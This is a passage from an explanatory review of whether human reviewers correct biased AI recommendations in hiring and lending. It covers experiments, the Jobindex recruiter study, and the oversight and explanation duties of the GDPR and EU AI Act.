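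The difference in the number of decisions casts doubt on the result. With eight decisions, a volunteer judged only four Black and four white candidates, so getting three right in one group and two in the other makes a gap of 25 points. An unbiased volunteer who was 60% accurate for both groups would show an average gap of about 27 points over eight decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The reported gaps in accuracy follow the same pattern and are slightly smaller. Daish and colleagues write that a simulation before the study had found no significant effect of this kind, but by this arithmetic the longer rounds could explain the whole improvement.

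If the effect is real, it can't have come from information in the charts, because they showed nothing true about the advice. The charts may have reminded people to be careful. To separate the effect of a reminder from that of information, the study would have needed a group that received only a plain warning. Daish and colleagues believe they ruled out a reminder effect by varying the order of the three conditions, but this controls for practice and fatigue, not for reminders.

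### Recruiters who produced fairer lists with AI

Evidence from a real workplace is more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a job. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown them a list of recommended candidates, which they can use or skip.

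Kaya and Bogers compared how often women and men were selected among qualified candidates. Recruiters working alone produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's. Recruiters who looked at the AI's recommendations and then searched for more candidates produced the fairest lists.

The recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. They may have used them more for jobs where fair lists were easier to produce, so the study can't establish that combining people and AI caused the improvement. The work also differed from the Commission's experiment in two ways that could matter. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender, so recruiters have less information on which they could discriminate. The recruiters could also add their own candidates, whereas the Commission's professionals had to pick one of two.

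### What European law requires

European law relies on reviewers like these. The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by automated means. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to interpret the system's output and decide not to use it. The Act also mentions the danger of relying on the system automatically, but it does not require any particular explanation technique. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for possible biases.

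The Act also gives someone significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems the right to have the organisation that made it explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Goyal's results suggest a limit to this right, because a rejected applicant could learn that her college counted against her without learning that the college stood in for her gender.

Under the Act's original timetable, the oversight duties and the right to an explanation were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

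The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, calls oversight "meaningful" if the person's active involvement improves decisions and is not a formality, and "effective" if it has a tangible benefit, such as preventing harm or promoting fairness. The professionals in the Commission's experiment had much of what Article 14 describes. They saw how each attribute counted, had a warning about the discriminatory model and could ignore its advice. Their oversight still wasn't effective by the EDPS's definition. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that the two laws pay too little attention to the quality of oversight, and that organisations should continually assess whether it works. It warns that human oversight could otherwise make things worse for the people affected.

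One can still defend human oversight on other grounds. *Better together* describes it as a normative and political choice that people might keep making even if machines could do the overseeing. An applicant may reasonably want a person to be answerable for a rejection, but that is no reason to expect fewer unfair rejections.

### Single decisions and whole models

The ethics committee in the argument for human review examines a model before release and decides whether anyone should use it. In these experiments, by contrast, the loan and parole volunteers judged one person at a time, and the Commission's professionals judged two at a time.

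In each set of ten loans, Goyal's participants saw the model accept three men and two women, a difference too small to reveal a pattern. A committee can ask for the acceptance rates over thousands of cases. The committee also doesn't choose between applicants, so its members' preference for people of their own nationality is less likely to affect the result.

The difficulty with proxies probably does apply to committees too. A committee member who sees that a college lowers a score needs to know who attends it, and the explanation doesn't include that information. Members might also rationalise a bias, as the loan volunteers did, although members have more time and don't have to predict who will repay. Loyalty to the employer could be a bigger problem for a committee inside the company that built the model, since refusing to release the model may cost the company far more than overriding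 one recommendation.

Committees also deliberate, whereas these experiments tested individuals. Daish and colleagues cite research in which group discussion reduced social bias and improved accuracy, but they also cite a finding that close-knit groups may care more about agreeing than about being right. No experiment asked a committee to approve or reject a biased model, so the experiments are much better evidence about routine human checks than about review before release.

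Goyal's participants could respond to the disclosed bias only by overturning individual predictions, and many left the biased prediction in place or answered "neutral". A committee with the same information could send the model back for repair or refuse to release it.
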